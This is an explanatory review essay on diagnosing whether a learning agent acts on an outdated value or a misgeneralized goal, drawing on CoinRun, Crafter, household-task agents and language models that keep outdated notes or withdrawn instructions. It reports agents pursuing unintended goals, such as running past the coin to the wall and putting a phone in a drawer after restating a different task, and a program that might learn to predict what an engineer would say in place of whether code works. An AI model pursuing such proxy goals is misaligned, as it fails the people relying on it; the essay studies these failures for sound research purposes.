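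The researchers then built CUPMem, which checks older notes whenever a new message arrives and marks the ones that no longer hold. It raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%. But on questions that required using the change without a reminder, the model scored only 32% when asked about the changed fact and 43% when asked about a related one. *PACMI* (2026) proposes also recording which notes depend on which, because a search will keep finding stale notes, which can still be highly relevant to a question.

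### Instructions the user has changed

An instruction can go out of date within a single conversation. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks such as programming and arithmetic into conversations in which a simulated user revises some requirements and withdraws others. Eight models completely solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when they got the final request in one message, but only 18% to 26% when they had to work it out from the conversations with the most changes.

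Conversation length explains little of the drop in scores. In one comparison, the average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.73 for a conversation without changes, and 0.47 for a conversation of the same length with changes. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model followed a withdrawn requirement, but the researchers kept only withdrawn requirements that would have changed the grade if followed.

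Zhang and colleagues also tried working out the current request separately from carrying it out. A program that kept an up-to-date list of requirements raised one model's score from 0.37 to 0.47. Giving the model the correct list raised the score to 0.55, still well below the 0.78 it scored when the whole request came in a single message. The old conversation remained in the context, so the model may still have used parts of it.

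An agent's earlier work can also still reflect an outdated instruction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a user who corrects a wrong assumption after the agent has started programming. The correction is in the conversation, but the plan, the choice of files and the unfinished code still follow the old assumption, much like the stale value of Left in the two-door example. The guide recommends restarting from the current specification.

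It is hard to tell how often this happens in practice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported problems, found that 13% of reports involved an agent violating an explicit instruction, while only 0.5% involved a failure to adapt when circumstances changed. Users may not always recognise a failure to adapt, or may describe it as something else.

The closest parallel to the rats' habits comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They trained models to copy recorded actions in household, science and shopping tasks. They then kept a recorded situation but changed the task to one for which the recorded action was wrong. In most cases, the longer a model had trained, the more often it took the recorded action anyway.

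In one example, the model was holding a phone beside a drawer, and its new task was to put two phones in a safe. It restated this task correctly and then put the phone in the drawer. It had the right instruction and had even repeated it, so this was a failure to act. The training rewarded nothing and only made recorded actions more likely, which makes the result more like a value-free habit than a stale value. Adding a penalty when a change of task made too little difference to the model's predictions raised its average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%. (Someone who saw only the phone go into the drawer might think that the agent had a different goal, a possibility that the section on CoinRun takes up.)

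## CoinRun: an outdated value or a different goal

An agent that keeps going to a place where there is no reward may be acting on a stale value, or it may have learned to pursue something that only happened to coincide with the reward during training. The standard example of the second problem comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced for testing learning agents. The player starts at the far left of a level and gets a reward only for reaching the coin at the far right. Touching a monster or other obstacle ends the level.

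### An agent that runs past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and the coin was always next to the wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

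An agent that only runs right will still hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that chose at random between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent did slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent ran past the coin and kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

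In another replication, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's average reward. In Langosco and colleagues' own comparison, the coin may have had a weak influence, because their agent ran past it somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have. But *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that its CoinRun agent's network did not represent the coin at all.

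A little variety in the coin's position during training largely prevents the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

### The policy and the value estimate disagree

The agent's network has two outputs, an *actor* (a stored policy that chooses the moves) and a *critic* (a value estimate that helps train the actor). Langosco and colleagues checked whether both had learned the same wrong goal.

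They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no significant difference. The researchers then changed the end wall so that the agent could run through it. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

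The critic had therefore learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. The actor chooses the moves, so a diagnosis of this agent has to cover its stored policy as well as its cached values, either of which can be out of date.

### What each diagnosis assumes

Shah and colleagues call a model *capable* of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task but does not do it, and its behaviour fits some other goal. The model does not need to represent that goal internally. An agent that gets stuck has instead lost a capability. This happened to one of their agents when they turned its view upside down.

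The wrong goal can survive training because it earns as much reward there as the right one. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if both have the same best policies in every training situation. They prove that if a training method could produce any of the agents that are fully competent in such an environment, it could produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. For example, a program trained on an engineer's correct labels for computer code might learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

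| | Stale value | Misgeneralized goal |
|---|---|---|
| Would the choice have been right here under the old conditions? | Yes | No |
| Must a reward or the environment's rules have changed? | Yes | No |
| What was missing? | An update after the change | Training that separated the goals |
| What if the old conditions return? | The choice is right again | The choice is still wrong |

The first row gives the clearest test, which is whether the agent's mistake would have been rewarded in the same situation during training. In a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, reaching the end wall would have earned no reward during training either. The agent's high value for a wall with no coin was never right, so it is not stale.

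Whether the value is outdated depends on how a state is defined. If a state is only the agent's position, the right-hand end once gave a reward of 10 and now gives none, so its value looks stale. If a state is everything on the screen, the right-hand end without the coin is a new state, and the network has generalized to it wrongly. The second definition is more useful here because the coin is visible, so a better-trained agent could have used it.

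The two diagnoses can overlap. In the two-door example, the value of Left was stale after rooms A and B swapped exits. The agent's behaviour also fits Shah and colleagues' definition, because training had never distinguished going Left from going to X, and a little tuning would have corrected the agent.

### Four variants of the game

Suppose a simplified level forks near the start. The upper path leads to a coin and the lower path leads to the end wall. The agent takes the lower path.

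Touching the wall used to give a reward of 10 and now gives none, while the coin has always given 6. If the agent has a stale value for the wall, it chose correctly until that reward ended, and it would be right again if the reward returned. If it had instead learned to move right, it would have gone wrong even while the wall still gave a reward, for example in a mirrored level with the end wall on the left.

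In CoinRun's training levels, only the coin earned a reward, and it was always at the wall. A stale value can't explain why the agent later went to the wall when the coin was elsewhere, because a wall without a coin had never earned a reward. If the agent had learned a misgeneralized goal, we would expect it to go wrong in the first level where the coin had moved, even with no change in what earns a reward, and it did.

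**The agent sees the change only at the wall.** An experimenter repeatedly puts the agent beside the bare wall, where it gets no reward, and then returns it to the start. As in the two-door example, a one-step learner with cached values will still take the lower path, while a planner will switch. This is true whether the reward used to come from the wall or from a coin that was always there, so the result mainly shows how the agent learns.

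**When learning is switched off**, the agent will keep running to the bare wall under either diagnosis, so its persistence doesn't show how strongly it "wants" to reach the wall. This was the case in the CoinRun tests, where the agents did not learn from the new levels.

### Changing the reward, then letting the agent relearn

The third variant is a revaluation test, like the unrewarded lever tests with rats. If the agent changes its choice at the start, that is evidence against a fixed attachment to the wall, although a neural network's values can also shift by accident because the values share weights. If the agent doesn't change its choice, it may have a stale value, a misgeneralized goal or no ability to learn.

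Artificial agents allow better experimental controls than rats do. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a trained machine can be copied exactly. An experimenter could put one copy beside a bare wall and another beside a wall with a coin, and repeat the test enough times to average out random choices. Any remaining difference in behavior would come from what the copies experienced at the wall.

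The rats also had a second test, in which the lever delivered food again. The equivalent for the agent is to let it run the whole path with learning switched on and count how many trips it takes to change course. This count is weak evidence of whether the agent has an outdated habit or a real goal.

Suppose two agents both value the lower path at 9 and the upper path at 5.4. One learned the 9 when the wall itself gave a reward, and the other learned it in levels where the coin was at the wall. Now the wall gives no reward, and there is one room between it and the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, both agents switch to the upper path after 14 trips. The learning rule uses only the current values and the new reward, so it makes no difference how the agents learned those values.

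Fast relearning can't rule out a misgeneralized goal, because Shah and colleagues' definition requires that a little tuning be enough to correct the agent. Slow relearning is also ambiguous, because a network that has never represented the coin may need a long time to learn to look for it, and so may an agent with a stale value and a low learning rate.

Relearning can remove a misgeneralized goal even without outside help. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent gets rewards for cutting down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. At first it was so unskilled that getting better at cutting always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and got almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave enough trees standing. Someone who saw only the recovery might have concluded that the agent had been using stale values.

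Neither revaluation nor relearning can work with a frozen agent. An experimenter can switch learning on in a copy, but how fast the copy recovers will depend partly on the learning rate the experimenter chooses.

A frozen language-model agent can still change through its context, so Schulz and Scheuber suggest starting a new conversation with nothing carried over to find out where a change in behaviour is stored. If the change disappears, it came from the context; otherwise, it is in the weights. This test can identify an outdated note in the context as the cause, but it can't distinguish an outdated habit in the weights from a misgeneralized goal.

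### New layouts

Layouts that separate the possible goals can also test frozen agents. The permeable wall separated moving right from reaching the wall. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. In the 102 cases where it did not have to pass through the line first, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned more about the colour than the shape.

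The same method could help test the household agent that put a phone in the nearest drawer when its task was to put two phones in a safe. A tester could start the agent on the other side of the room. It should go and find a drawer if it had a goal of storing phones in drawers, but would probably do something else if it had only learned to copy an action that followed a particular scene.

An agent may also fail in a new layout because the layout is too hard. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour. To help tell whether skill is the problem, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also measures performance in levels where the true goal and a suspected false goal agree, and how well the agent achieves the false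 goal where they differ. An agent that does well on both checks but fails at the true goal probably isn't failing for lack of skill.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to make this distinction. They compare how well an agent's path is explained by pursuit of some goal and by a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. In a simple grid, a simulated agent that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random unless it came across its old route had a probability of 0.07. But an agent with a stale value would also walk straight to the old location, so it would get the same probability as the first agent.

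New layouts can therefore reveal what an agent pursues, but not whether that thing was ever rewarded. They also leave some goals indistinguishable, such as "move right" and "move away from the start" in the permeable wall test. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove a more general limit in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their example, a medical program can predict exactly how each treatment affects its patients. Two different internal models could explain everything it does, but would lead it to choose opposite treatments for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure, so even complete records of its earlier behaviour could not show which treatment it would choose for them.

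### Reading the critic in Crafter

A tester can also change one detail of a situation and see how the agent's value estimate changes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, using an agent that had played the survival game Crafter for 10 billion steps. The agent earns a reward the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and small rewards or penalties when its health changes.

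Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. If the critic has learned only that diamonds are associated with rewards, adding a diamond should raise its value estimate whether or not the agent has the pickaxe. If it has learned that the pickaxe is required, the estimate should be highest when both the diamond and the pickaxe are present. The researchers froze the network, took situations from 10,000 games, and added or removed one thing at a time.

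| Expected result | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A diamond with an iron pickaxe is worth more than either alone or neither | 95.6% |
| Iron with a stone pickaxe is worth more than either alone or neither | 87.7% |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 99.3% |
| Water nearby matters most when the agent is thirsty and in poor health | 82.3% |

The critic had also learned to use the items the agent carries as a shortcut for estimating the rewards still to come. The agent has no memory, but the more it is carrying, the more rewards it has usually collected already. When the researchers swapped the items it carried early and late in a game, the late items lowered the estimate in both situations in 89% of games. The shortcut is useful in normal play, but if someone gave a new player a full set of tools, the critic would probably underestimate the remaining rewards. Like the CoinRun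 critic's high value for a bare wall, that error would come from a pattern that held in training, not from an old reward.

The diamond and iron tests used only moments just before the agent collected the item, so they don't show whether the critic's value estimates account for how to reach a distant one. Stone, which the agent can also mine, replaced the missing diamonds and iron, so the comparison was not completely neutral.

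In CoinRun, the equivalent is to add or remove the coin and the wall separately. This would show which of them the critic values, but not whether it values the wall because reaching it used to bring reward or because it confused the wall with the coin. Checking whether the values along the path agree, as in the two-door example, can show that an agent has reached the wall with no coin there but has not yet updated its values for the earlier steps. Otherwise, its values will look consistent under either explanation.

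The actor may also do something the critic does not favour, as it did at the permeable wall, so testers should examine the policy too. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy in the form of a readable decision tree that solved a grid task where the goal was always in the top right corner. Its rules showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and not step into lava, with no rule for getting around lava. The rules therefore suggested in advance that the policy would have trouble if the goal and the lava moved.

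Some strange behaviour comes from an agent pursuing a badly designed reward, rather than from an outdated value or a different goal. The Crafter agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava. Naderi and colleagues explain that dying this way carried no penalty, while staying alive with few achievements left meant risking small penalties for lost health. When they added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava.

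### What the training records can settle

Training records are the best evidence of whether a value was once right. A developer can check whether the agent was ever rewarded for reaching the wall without a coin there, and whether the coin was ever placed away from the wall. If the developer saved earlier versions of the agent, testing them with a moved coin can show whether those versions made the same mistake before any reported change. The developer can also retrain the agent from scratch with the coin moved in a few levels. If that prevents the mistake, as it did in CoinRun, the lack of variety in training was probably the cause.

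Training records do not always show whether an agent has an outdated value or a different goal, because training can include situations that distinguish two goals but too few for the agent to learn the difference. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection. Each training episode lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them. In longer tests, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. It had been rewarded in training for apples and never for shields, so the information it needed was available. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

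An agent can also persist in the wrong behaviour despite receiving clear evidence against it. In another of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent kept following it and collecting penalties, even though it received its past rewards as an input. Following a bad partner would have led to penalties during training too, but the agent had never had one, so this only looks like a stale value for following the partner.

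### Agents with both faults

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents that had learned one goal after another. Each agent first learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a black diamond. Most then trained with another object. The researchers tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, many of which the agents had never seen.

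The agents kept some of their preference for the first object's colour and shape after the second stage, even when the second object had neither. Suppose black diamonds gave reward in the first stage and only red crosses did in the second. If an agent still goes to black diamonds afterwards, its value for them is stale, because it has not learned that they stopped giving reward. If it also goes to red diamonds, which never gave reward, it has generalized from the shape. One preference can therefore be partly stale and partly misgeneralized.

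Brown and Young predict such preferences with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and each training stage raises the values of the current object's features until their sum reaches a fixed target. In the simplest case, all feature values start at zero and are learned equally fast. With a target of 4, training on black diamonds gives black and diamond a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a black cross, it is already worth 2 because it is black, so training adds 1 to black and 1 to cross to bring it to 4. The black diamond is then worth 3 + 2 = 5, so the agent prefers its old goal to its new one, although the second stage never rewarded the old goal.

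The full model also accounts for some features being easier to learn than others, and shape usually mattered more than colour. The full model predicted the preferences better than a version based only on the last training stage. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to have had only a modest effect. The experiments used one kind of network, one learning method and one run per training sequence.

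### Can an agent without a model have the wrong goal?

A sceptic could object that this distinction means nothing for a purely model-free agent, which has no separate record of what is rewarding. The agent goes right because the stored number for going right is higher, and "a stale value for the wall" and "a goal of reaching the wall" both describe that number.

The distinction is easier to make for an agent that plans. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner with separate models of how the world works and what is rewarding. Correcting errors in its model of the world should help, but if its model of rewards is biased, a better model of the world may only help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. The paper extends the idea of an internal goal to model-free agents by including anything they have learned that plays a similar role to a reward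 model.

Another possibility is that some supposedly model-free agents do contain models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment. But the proof does not cover agents that look only one step ahead, and the CoinRun agent learned a single task, so this result can't answer the objection for that agent.

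The objection is largely right for an agent that stores its values in a table. If the table lists only the agent's position, moving the coin changes the correct values for the same entries, so the stored ones become stale. If the table also lists the coin's position, the agent has no learned value for the new situation and therefore can't generalize one wrongly.

A neural network produces values and actions for situations it has never met, in patterns that testers can study. The CoinRun actor kept moving to the right beyond the wall, where it had never received a reward and no value stored during training could have been correct. Its behaviour there depends on what it learned to respond to, even if it has no explicit goal.

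The best reply to the sceptic is that the diagnosis depends on how the value became wrong, as well as on what the value is. Two agents with identical networks will behave identically until they learn something new, but their diagnoses can differ because their training did. The difference matters to whoever has to correct them. If the wall once gave reward and the agent already values the coin correctly, it will go to the coin after a few more unrewarded trips to the wall. Those trips can also teach the CoinRun agent to stop running to the wall, but it needs levels with coins in different places to learn what to look for instead.
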